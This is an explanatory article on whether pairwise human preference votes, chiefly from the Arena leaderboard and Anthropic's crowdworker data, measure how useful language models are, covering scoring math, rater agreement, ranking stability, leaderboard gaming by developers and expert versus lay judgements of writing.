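# How well pairwise human preference ratings measure the usefulness of language models

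## Preference votes, usefulness and the argument that links them

A pairwise preference rating, or vote, is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use votes to train a model to write the kind of answer people pick. They also use votes to rank each model by how often people pick its answers.

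The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website that shows visitors two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. By late June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million users a month. It is now also a business that earns its revenue by selling companies detailed analyses of how models fare with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts its annualised revenue at $100 million.

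People read the scores in two ways. The modest reading is that a higher score means visitors like a model's answers more, and LMArena has described its leaderboard as showing "which AI models people genuinely prefer". The more ambitious reading is that a higher score means the model is more useful. The company leans toward this reading too. When it announced its new name, Arena, it wrote that its users' activity generates "signals of real-world utility that no static benchmark can capture" (a static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions). Inferring the second reading from the first requires several premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

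### One vote, from prompt to button

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes how visitors compare two models and vote. Suppose a visitor wants help with an email turning down a wedding invitation. She submits her request, and the site shows her answers from two models it has selected, without naming them. She can keep chatting with both until she makes up her mind. She then votes for one of the two answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after she votes, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote from someone who already knew which models they were does not count towards the ranking.

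If a user continues the conversation after voting, a new pair of models responds. In the version of the site that opened in May 2025, both new models were given the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. A later vote therefore partly measures how well a model continues from another model's answer. About 70% of the votes in that data were the first of their session, so they don't have this problem.

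Arena asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs" (*How It Works*), and gives them no marking scheme and little other guidance. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain the pairwise format in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that describes the original site. They reasoned that a large crowd would never agree on one grading standard, but that anyone can say which of two answers they like better.

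The "both are bad" button carries a different kind of information from the other three, because it records a judgement of the answers against the voter's own standard rather than against each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a vote using the quality the voter perceives in each answer and the threshold an answer must reach before she will accept it. If neither answer reaches the threshold, she rejects both. Otherwise she picks the one that seems better. The threshold can change, and voters did become harder to please, though on the whole they went on preferring the same models. In 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The stronger model's share of the votes that named a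 winner showed no trend in 2024.

Many votes do not pick a winner. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 27.5% of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 were ties or "both are bad".

### Paid crowdworkers and volunteer voters

Arena's voters are volunteers. The other main source of votes is crowdworkers, people without special expertise whom a company pays to rate answers, and the early work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is a well-documented case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited workers through the job sites Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Each worker held a written conversation with a model about any text task they liked, such as a question, an edit or a decision to talk through. At every turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful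 and honest one, and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and gave the rest equal weight, so their data contain no ties. (In a second task, meant to expose faults, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply.)

Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, but told them to ask themselves whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. It also told them to check specific factual claims and to distrust every web link, because the model had no internet access and often invented addresses. One worked example was a question about how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. A reply with a made-up statistic about pet owners counted as bad, and plain, correct advice that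 suggested seeing a vet if things went wrong counted as very good.

It is unclear how closely workers followed the guidance. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and report that workers often preferred replies with links that led nowhere, even though a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to catch. When the researchers chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers chose them by the sophistication of their own writing, which was easier to judge than their votes. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers on about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

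Unlike these workers, Arena's volunteers are unpaid and untrained, and they write their own prompts for their own reasons. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Their conversations were in more than 100 languages, though 77% were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most of the volunteers to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Arena now describes them as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Model developers also use Arena to test unreleased versions under code names, and they publish scores only for the versions they release.

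The format has spread beyond chat. *DSArena* (2026), which collects votes on complete data-analysis reports, lists Copilot Arena and SciArena as predecessors. Copilot Arena shows programmers pairs of code suggestions while they work, and SciArena has people vote on long answers to scientific questions.

Most of the public data come from volunteers. The log that Arena's founders released in August 2024 holds about 1.8 million votes, compared with about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's workers. Research on votes therefore mainly describes volunteers and may not apply to crowdworkers. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid per task, which rewarded speed. They often had to make up a need to have something to ask, so they had less of a stake in whether the reply met it. Unlike Arena's visitors, however, they were instructed to look for invented facts.

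### From votes to a score

A pile of votes on shifting pairs of models does not yet make a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives every model one number, and the gap between two numbers fixes how often one model should beat the other. On the scale that Arena uses, if model A has score a and model B has score b, then

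P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, and many people still call the results Elo scores. A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with base e instead of base 10, so one unit on their scale equals about 174 points on this one.

For the week from 31 August to 6 September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's rankings, listed Anthropic's claude-fable-5 first overall with 1507 points and Alibaba's qwen3.8-max twenty-second with 1480. The difference b − a is −27. Dividing by 400 gives −0.0675, ten to that power is about 0.856, and 1/1.856 is 0.539, so the leader should win about 54% of the votes between the two. With the stated margins of error (5 points for one model and 6 for the other, taken as independent), the prediction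 lies between 53% and 55%. The gap is therefore real but small. With a gap of 100 points the leader should win 64% of the votes, and with a gap of 400 points it should win 91%.

The formula doesn't account for ties, so 54% is best understood as a share of the votes that have a winner. If 27.5% of all votes had no winner, as in the 2025 data, the top-ranked model would win about 39 of every 100 votes and lose about 33. Voters would then prefer it less than half the time.

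The score has no meaningful zero, so only differences between scores carry information. LMArena has fixed the scale by holding one old model, mixtral-8x7b, at 1114 points, but adding 500 to every score would change no prediction. A 100-point gap can therefore separate two very poor models or two excellent ones. Each model also gets a single score for everything it does, which forces the predicted results to be consistent with one another. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, the formula predicts that A beats C four to one. Actual votes may not follow this pattern, particularly when A writes good poems and C writes good code.

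The third feature is an adjustment for length and layout. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, added terms to the formula for the length of the two answers and for their headers, bold type and list items, to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. Arena still uses this adjustment. Where it applies, the 54% is a prediction for two answers that match in length and layout.

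### What rating protocols assume about raters

A win rate also doesn't show how strongly voters preferred one answer to another. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examines this problem with two ideas from economics. It treats a model as a lottery in which a given prompt may produce any of a great many texts, some more likely than others. It also gives each rater a utility function, which assigns every text a number for how good the rater finds it. Preferring one model to another then means preferring to enter its lottery. Raters can't compare the lotteries directly because they see only a few of the possible texts, so every evaluation protocol has to derive a preference between models from opinions about single texts, and each makes unstated assumptions in doing so.

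Their main target was the protocol that dominated research on text generation at the time, in which raters grade each text from 1 to 5 and researchers average the grades. The average reflects a rater's preference only if three things hold:

- The rater values a model at the average utility of its texts. This breaks down when one sort of failure spoils everything. A company may prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y and yet have no use for either once both occasionally produce offensive text.
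- The steps on the scale are equally large in the rater's mind, and rounding to whole grades does no harm. It can do a lot of harm. Say a rater always rounds up. Model X produces two texts worth exactly 3.0 each, and model Y produces texts worth 2.1 and 3.1. X is better on average, 3.0 against 2.6, but the grades are 3 and 3 for X and 3 and 4 for Y, so Y comes out ahead.
- Different raters mean the same thing by the top and the bottom of the scale. A rater who spreads grades between 0 and 100 pulls an average five times as hard as one who stays between 40 and 60.

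Pairwise votes avoid the last two problems because nobody has to use a scale. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the verdict that depended on a private standard drifted while the comparison stayed stable. But votes don't record how strong each preference is. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a model can win more than half its comparisons and still be the one people would rather avoid, if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

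In a hypothetical comparison, model X gives an answer worth 6 to the rater in nine cases out of ten, and model Y gives one worth 5. In the tenth case, X tells the user to run a command that deletes a folder, which is worth −50, while Y's answer is again worth 5. X wins 90% of the votes, which puts it 382 rating points ahead, roughly fourteen times the gap between first and twenty-second place on Arena in September 2026. But X's answers are worth 0.4 on average, and Y's are worth 5. Whether that makes Y the better model depends on how one weighs rare disasters, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hold that there is no canonical answer. One rater may judge by the share of wins, and another by the worst thing each model does.

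Their remedy was to show each rater several outputs from both systems and ask for the probability that one system is the better writer. They tested it with 90 crowdworkers on stories by human authors and four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The method recovered all five of the orderings they expected, while averaged grades recovered two. This is decent evidence against averaging grades, though "expected" mainly meant that the larger model should win. The experiment did not include pairwise voting, so the objection to votes rests on the reasoning in the example. How much that objection matters in practice depends on how often models fail badly and whether voters notice when they do.

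### Usefulness and four things close to it

In this framework, utility is how good a text seems to the rater, and a text can seem good without helping anyone. From here on, usefulness means how far a model's answers help people achieve what they were trying to do. Four other things accompany usefulness so often that people substitute them for it, but all five can differ in a single case.

A tenant who wants her deposit back asks a model for a letter to her landlord. The letter is firm, fluent and looks like a lawyer's work, and she thinks it is excellent. Its perceived quality, meaning how good an answer seems to a person on reading it, is therefore high. Its correctness is mixed, because it demands payment within 14 days and the law where she lives allows the landlord 30, an error that matters in an otherwise sound letter. A friend catches the mistake, and she changes the number and sends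 the rest. The answer was moderately useful, since the job took her half an hour instead of an evening. Her satisfaction is low, because she is still annoyed about the error that night when the chatbot's maker asks for a rating, and she gives two stars out of five. The outcome is also bad, because the landlord turns out to be bankrupt and she never gets the money back, which no letter could have changed.

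Had she been on Arena, she would have voted at the first of these moments, before the friend had read a word.

The case also shows why usefulness is hard to observe directly. Usefulness here means how much further the tenant got with the answer than she would have got without it, or with another model's answer, but she experiences only one of these situations. An outcome is easier to record, but it depends on the landlord's finances as well as the model's help. Separating the two requires comparing many tenants who had the help with many who did not.

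### Reliability, validity and criterion

Three terms from psychological testing apply here. *Reliability* is how far repeated measurement gives the same result. An analyst can check the reliability of votes by having the same person judge the same pair twice, having two people judge it once each, or splitting a year's votes at random and comparing the two rankings. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular thing. It is a property of the interpretation, so the same Arena score may be a valid forecast of which answer next week's visitors will pick and a poor forecast of which model's code will run. A *criterion* is an independent measure of the thing of interest, used to check the score. For code, the criterion might be the share of tests that a program passes.

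A score's reliability limits its validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, even if the criterion contains no error, so a score with a reliability of 0.64 can have a correlation of 0.8 at most. A single vote is noisy, but averaging many votes makes the score much more reliable. About 600 decisive votes between two models are enough to tell a 54% share of the votes from an even split.

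Errors that voters share do not average out. If nearly everyone overlooks the same false claim, collecting more votes repeats the mistake while shrinking the margin of error around the score. The "±5" beside a score of 1507 describes how much the score would vary with a new sample of similar votes, not whether the voters were right.

### The case for votes

Votes became popular for good reasons, most obviously their low cost. To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the site's battles again. The students could use a search engine, and each judgement took three to five minutes. At that pace, 82 million comparisons would take more than four million hours of skilled work. Arena's visitors provide comparisons for free in exchange for using models that would otherwise cost money.

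Votes also need no answer key. Most benchmarks rely on questions with known answers, so they can't cover tasks like writing a eulogy or planning a week's meals. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules, and many chatbot requests fit that description. A fixed set of questions can also leak into a model's training data, but Arena's prompts keep changing. By LMArena's count, around 70% of each month's prompts are new.

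On Arena, the person who asks the question also judges the answers. She knows things that a hired expert could not, such as that the cousin getting married is touchy and that two paragraphs would be too long. LMArena also argues that because voters are unpaid, they vote only because they care which answer is better, and nobody pushes them to vote when they are unsure. This is plausible, but unpaid voters also lose nothing by voting carelessly.

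The person who asks a question is the best judge of what she wanted, but she is often a weak judge of the facts, since people ask a model questions largely because they don't know the answers. The check with the graduate students partly supports this. Voters agreed with the individual experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while the two experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors, and they conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

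That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because every battle pitted GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, against a clearly weaker one, and the experts favoured it in 82% to 89% of cases. Someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the responses would have matched the experts about as well as the voters did. The check does show that voters and experts put the same model first, and that the voters understated its lead.

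### The argument in four premises

The inference from votes to usefulness can now stand in full. If model A has a higher Bradley–Terry score than model B, then A is more useful, provided that:

1. Votes are consistent enough to order models. They would not be if people voted more or less at random, and some do: Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in Arena's data that contained only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still named a winner for 79% of them.
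2. Raters can perceive what makes an answer good. A flaw that takes work to uncover, like the dead links that Anthropic's workers rewarded, can leave the worse answer with the vote.
3. The prompts and raters represent the use in question. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied concern programming and software, so a publisher or a clinic that goes by the overall score is relying heavily on other people's work.
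4. What people prefer on reading is what helps them after use. A student may like the answer that solves the whole exercise for her and then be unable to do the next one alone.

Premise 1 is about reliability, and the other three are about validity. All four must hold, and how well they hold depends on the task. Premise 2, for example, is easy to satisfy when someone compares two birthday poems, but hard when she compares two proofs or two translations from a language she cannot read.

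Different users of a leaderboard need different parts of the argument. Someone who wants to know which of two models Arena's visitors will like better next month needs only premise 1. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers also needs premise 3, because its customers may not resemble Arena's visitors, but it doesn't need premise 4 if its main goal is to please them. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge instructions needs all four premises, as well as some protection against the rare disastrous answer.

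## How consistent the votes and rankings are

Two people may pick different answers from the same pair, and a leaderboard's order may change when different people vote. But a ranking can be very stable even when individual voters often disagree, because averaging their votes cancels much of the disagreement. A stable ranking can still be wrong if voters share a bias.

### What agreement between two raters implies

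Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each of two raters picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and ordinary users agreed on 68% of a sample of votes on answers built on web search. Putting 0.68 into the formula gives p = 0.8, so this level of agreement is compatible with raters who are right four times out of five, even though it looks close to the 50% expected by chance. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers gives a p of about 0.75.

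The 0.8 is a rough figure. The sample had at most 100 votes, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 77%, which puts p between 0.71 and 0.87. The experts were probably also better judges than the users. If the experts were right 90% of the time, 68% agreement would mean the users were right only 72.5% of the time.

A deeper problem is that p = 0.2 also solves the equation. Two raters who each pick the worse answer 80% of the time agree just as often as two who each pick the better answer 80% of the time. This could happen if the wrong answers in a sample were better written. Raters' errors may also not be independent. Two people who always choose the longer answer will agree on every pair, regardless of which answer is better.

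Two people can also vote differently without either making a mistake, for example if one wants a funny wedding toast and the other wants a short one. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement of this kind because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. Agreement rates are therefore evidence about consistency, but they are little evidence of accuracy until someone checks the answers.

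### Which errors more votes remove

If a model wins a share P of n votes, the standard error of that share is √(P(1 − P)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many votes. For two closely matched models, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 votes and half a percentage point with 10,000, which is about 3.5 points on Arena's scale.

Careless voting makes this slower but doesn't ruin it. Say one vote in five is a coin flip. A model that attentive voters would prefer 60% of the time now wins 58%, and its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 56. The better model is still ahead, and it just takes more votes to be sure of it. (This assumes that careless voters are spread evenly over the models.)

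Jung and colleagues found that 79% of votes on bare greetings named a winner, compared with 72.5% in the data as a whole. These votes look careless, because two replies to "hi there" usually give a person very little to choose between. Jung and colleagues suspect that people chose arbitrarily, which is plausible, but the 79% alone can't establish it because some people may prefer a warmer hello. Checking whether the same models kept winning on greetings would help distinguish taste from noise. Greetings make up only about 1% of the prompts, but the votes on them show that many people don't choose a tie even when there is nothing to decide.

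Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that voters share. Suppose two models are equally useful, but one wins 55% of the votes because of its cheerful tone. After 100 votes, the 95% interval for its win rate is 45% to 65%, which includes an even split. After 10,000 votes, the interval is 54% to 56%, and the leaderboard shows a statistically clear lead of 35 points. That lead is larger than the gap between first and twenty-second place in September 2026, even though the two models are equally useful.

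Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in its votes. In March 2026 the company began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The preference for the left cancels out over many votes if each model appears on both sides equally often. The other bias doesn't cancel out, because it helps the companies whose models people were already talking to. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its formula, much as it does for length and layout. This method works well for biases that someone has noticed and can measure from the data. To correct for a preference for answers that sound right but are wrong, someone would first have to find out which answers were right.

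### How noise weakens a correlation

Vote noise also affects any attempt to check votes against something else, such as expert grades or test results. The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_votes × R_criterion)

where r_true is the correlation that error-free measurements would show, and the two R's are the reliabilities of the votes and of the criterion. This is known as attenuation.

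The effect is large for single votes. Under the two-rater model above, the correlation between two people's votes is (2p − 1)² if the better answer appears equally often on each side. With p = 0.8, this correlation is 0.36. That is the reliability of one vote, and it limits the vote's correlation with any criterion to 0.6. If the true correlation were 0.8, a researcher would observe 0.48. If the criterion were expert grades with a reliability of 0.64, the observed correlation would fall to 0.38, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that voters hardly notice quality.

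Scores for whole models are much more reliable. Their reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and each score has a standard error of 3, reliability exceeds 0.99. The top 22 models in September 2026 were all within 27 points of each other, so their standard deviation was probably around 8 points, which gives a reliability of about 0.88. That still allows a correlation of up to 0.94 with a criterion measured without error. So if Arena scores predict something poorly, random noise in the votes is rarely enough to explain it. The formula can't detect shared bias, though, because any consistent effect on the scores counts as reliable.

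### Two votes that decided first place

These figures seem to conflict with a result by Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that support the gap most, and then recalculates all the scores to check the result. Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

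Both of these votes were upsets, in which the second-placed version lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets have unusual influence in a Bradley–Terry fit because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down with a force of 0.95, while a win pulls it up with a force of only 0.05. A loss to an equal opponent pulls it down with a force of 0.5.

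Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to other kinds of change. On a dataset of the same 57,477 votes, their search changed the top model by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. (Neither search is sure to find the smallest possible set, which is why the counts for removal differ.)

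When two competitors are nearly tied, removing a few well-chosen results is enough to swap their order. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on professional basketball, and removing 17 of 109,892 games swapped the top two teams. Those teams were very close, and few people would conclude from the swap that basketball results are mostly luck.

The searches also pick the most damaging votes out of tens of thousands, so they disrupt the rankings more than random changes would. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. Even the 30 most damaging reversals they found left Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings on which 1 means identical, at about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs changed places. In a stricter test, the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence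 intervals no longer overlapped, which took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19.

The votes are therefore consistent enough to establish the broad order of models, but often not to determine which one ranks first. Arena's leaderboard now shows this uncertainty by giving a range next to each model's rank. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above that model's. Arena counts models with overlapping ranges as tied.

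MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much sturdier than the other datasets in the comparison. Changing its top model required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain this. The number of models may also matter, because MT-bench includes only six, and fewer models usually means wider gaps between them. Their results show that wide gaps make a ranking sturdier, so the comparison is weak evidence for using experts.

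Worst-case results matter more when someone is trying to cheat, since a cheat can choose which votes to cast. Huang and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Min and colleagues found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of votes with random ones and saw two models move by up to five places, so widespread careless voting can matter too, at least among closely matched models. In July 2025, Arena tightened its filter against over-repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and its filter against prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4%. In September, it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

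Removing a whole model disrupts the rankings more than removing votes does. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena avoids much of this problem by still counting votes that involve retired models.

### Similar models and the limits of a single score

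Some errors would remain even with unlimited, careful votes, because a single score per model can't describe every matchup. The assumption behind such scores goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If this *choice axiom* holds, each option can have a single score, and the scores determine the odds for every pair.

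The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details in which they differ, and so chooses the slightly better one more often than its general appeal would suggest. The choice between either recording and a quite different piece is largely a matter of taste.

Language models come in families of this kind. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested Debreu's prediction on the 1.8 million votes that Arena's founders released in 2024. They added a multiplier k to the formula:

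log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

The factor k measures how much more one-sided the votes between two models are than their scores imply, and it is 1 for unrelated models. The estimated k is 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes with a winner, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%.

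A likely explanation is that related models share quirks. Suppose some voters dislike the way Llama models open their answers. That dislike obscures the difference in quality whenever a Llama model is compared with a model from another family. When both answers come from Llama models, it cancels out and the remaining differences decide the vote. Consistent with this explanation, Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of answers with more similar wording got more one-sided votes. But the same pattern could arise because voters have different tastes and related models appeal to the same people. Arena's data can't separate the two explanations.

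The size of the effect is also uncertain. Related models tie more often (44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models), and counting all ties lowers k for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. A smaller 2025 dataset gave k between 1.15 and 1.24 for the three kinds of relationship. All of these estimates are above 1, so the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

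Correcting for family ties between models hardly changes the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes in the 2024 data are between unrelated models, and the correction moved no model by more than 8 points. Family ties matter a good deal to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, and who is better off comparing the two directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two related models estimated their win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 percentage points however many the researchers added.

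Bakshi and colleagues also found that results between pairs of models scattered more widely around the formula's predictions than chance alone would produce. A margin of error that accounts only for chance would have to be about 30% wider to cover the scatter in the 2024 data, and about 6% wider in the 2025 data.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company can also introduce error by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the highest score. If the variants are equally good, their scores still differ slightly by luck, and the highest is probably too high. The expected excess is 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten, and 2.25 with fifty. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, one standard error is about 6 points, so the highest score among fifty equally good variants should be about 14 points too high.

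Arena allowed such testing, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented its extent. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the model made public after 27 private tests appeared in second place. To measure the benefit of such testing, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

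Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. This is correct, since two identical copies with margins of error of about 20 points will typically differ by about 12. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher score is presenting noise as evidence of quality.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe the results of their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. This is close to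 the 14 points from the simple calculation above and is the better estimate of what luck alone contributes. Eleven points is small compared with the range of the whole leaderboard, but in September 2026 it was two fifths of the gap between first and twenty-second place.

Arena made some changes after the dispute. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 marked models as "provisional" if their makers had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and the mark stayed until a model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary". If old and new votes count equally, 3,000 new votes would halve an 11-point excess. Singh and colleagues had also complained that some companies' models appeared in battles far more often than other companies' models. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to battles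 between frequently shown models, which widened its confidence intervals.

Singh and colleagues also called for LMArena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for example at three, but it adopted neither change. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results in private. Outsiders may also find the ranking harder to check. In May 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but the April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentions releasing only "a fraction of the data".

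New votes correct for luck in private testing, but a variant that won because visitors like it more will keep winning after release. Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is right if "better" means that visitors like the model more, but such a model isn't necessarily more useful. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, grades ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would raise a real Arena score.

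Meta's own entry is a more direct example. In April 2025, Arena said that the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the site as a separate entry. More votes would have measured the customised version's appeal more precisely, but would not have shown whether it helped anyone more.

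## Writing, editing and advice

Votes measure usefulness best when people want something to read. Someone who asks for a limerick about her cat mainly wants to enjoy it, so if she likes it, it has mostly served its purpose. She can also judge nearly everything that matters about it by reading it. Two premises of the argument are therefore close to true by definition, though how close depends on what the text is for. The first is that raters can perceive what makes an answer good, and the second is that what they prefer on reading is what helps them afterwards.

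### A poem, an edit and a cover letter

When a person wants a poem to pin above her own desk, only her judgement matters. The poem she prefers is the better one for her purpose, even if its metre is clumsier. Her vote can be wrong only in small ways, for example if she picks the funnier poem and tires of the joke within a week.

An edit also has to preserve the writer's meaning. Say a researcher asks for a tighter version of "The drug may lower the risk of stroke in some patients over 60." One model returns "The drug may lower stroke risk in some patients over 60", and the other returns "The drug lowers stroke risk after 60". The second is shorter, but it makes a stronger claim than she did. She knows what she meant, so she can catch the change if she compares each edit with her original line by line. But with a ten-page report, she may just read both edits and pick the one that sounds better.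 Her vote then measures fluency, and she may publish the stronger claim without noticing.

A cover letter's usefulness depends on how the employer judges it. The applicant can check the facts about her own career better than anyone, so her preference is some evidence of a letter's quality. But she sees only two letters, while the employer may see two hundred, many of them written with the same few models. A sentence that seems polished to her may resemble many the employer has already read that morning. When she picks the letter more likely to get her an interview, she is guessing at someone else's taste, and her guess is less reliable the more readers' tastes differ.

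### Expert and lay readers

Expert writers and lay readers can differ greatly in which writing they prefer. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Three language models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the same instructions and sample passages. This produced 150 pairs of human and machine passages with the same content. Three of the writers and five lay readers judged each pair without knowing which passage was human, and no writer judged their own work. Most of the three writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while most of the five lay readers preferred it in 44.0%.

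Lay readers tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and more often quoted particular lines. One lay reader liked an imitation of David Foster Wallace less because of its "unbearably long" sentences, although the task was to imitate his style and he was known for very long sentences.

Lay readers also disagreed with one another. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a larger experiment, collected judgements from 28 trained writers and 516 general readers. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. If one passage in each pair really were better, the two-rater model from the previous section would imply that a trained writer picks it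 about 82% of the time and a general reader about 64%. Despite this low agreement, the general readers had a statistically clear overall preference for machine writing, choosing the machine passage in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

The gap between the two groups nearly closed when Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison on 90 pairs. The experts preferred the machine passage in 62.2% of pairs and the lay readers in 68.9%. The researchers suggest that the extra training removed the clichés and overwrought phrasing that the experts had disliked. If so, lay votes predict expert opinion least reliably when one text has faults that only trained readers mind.

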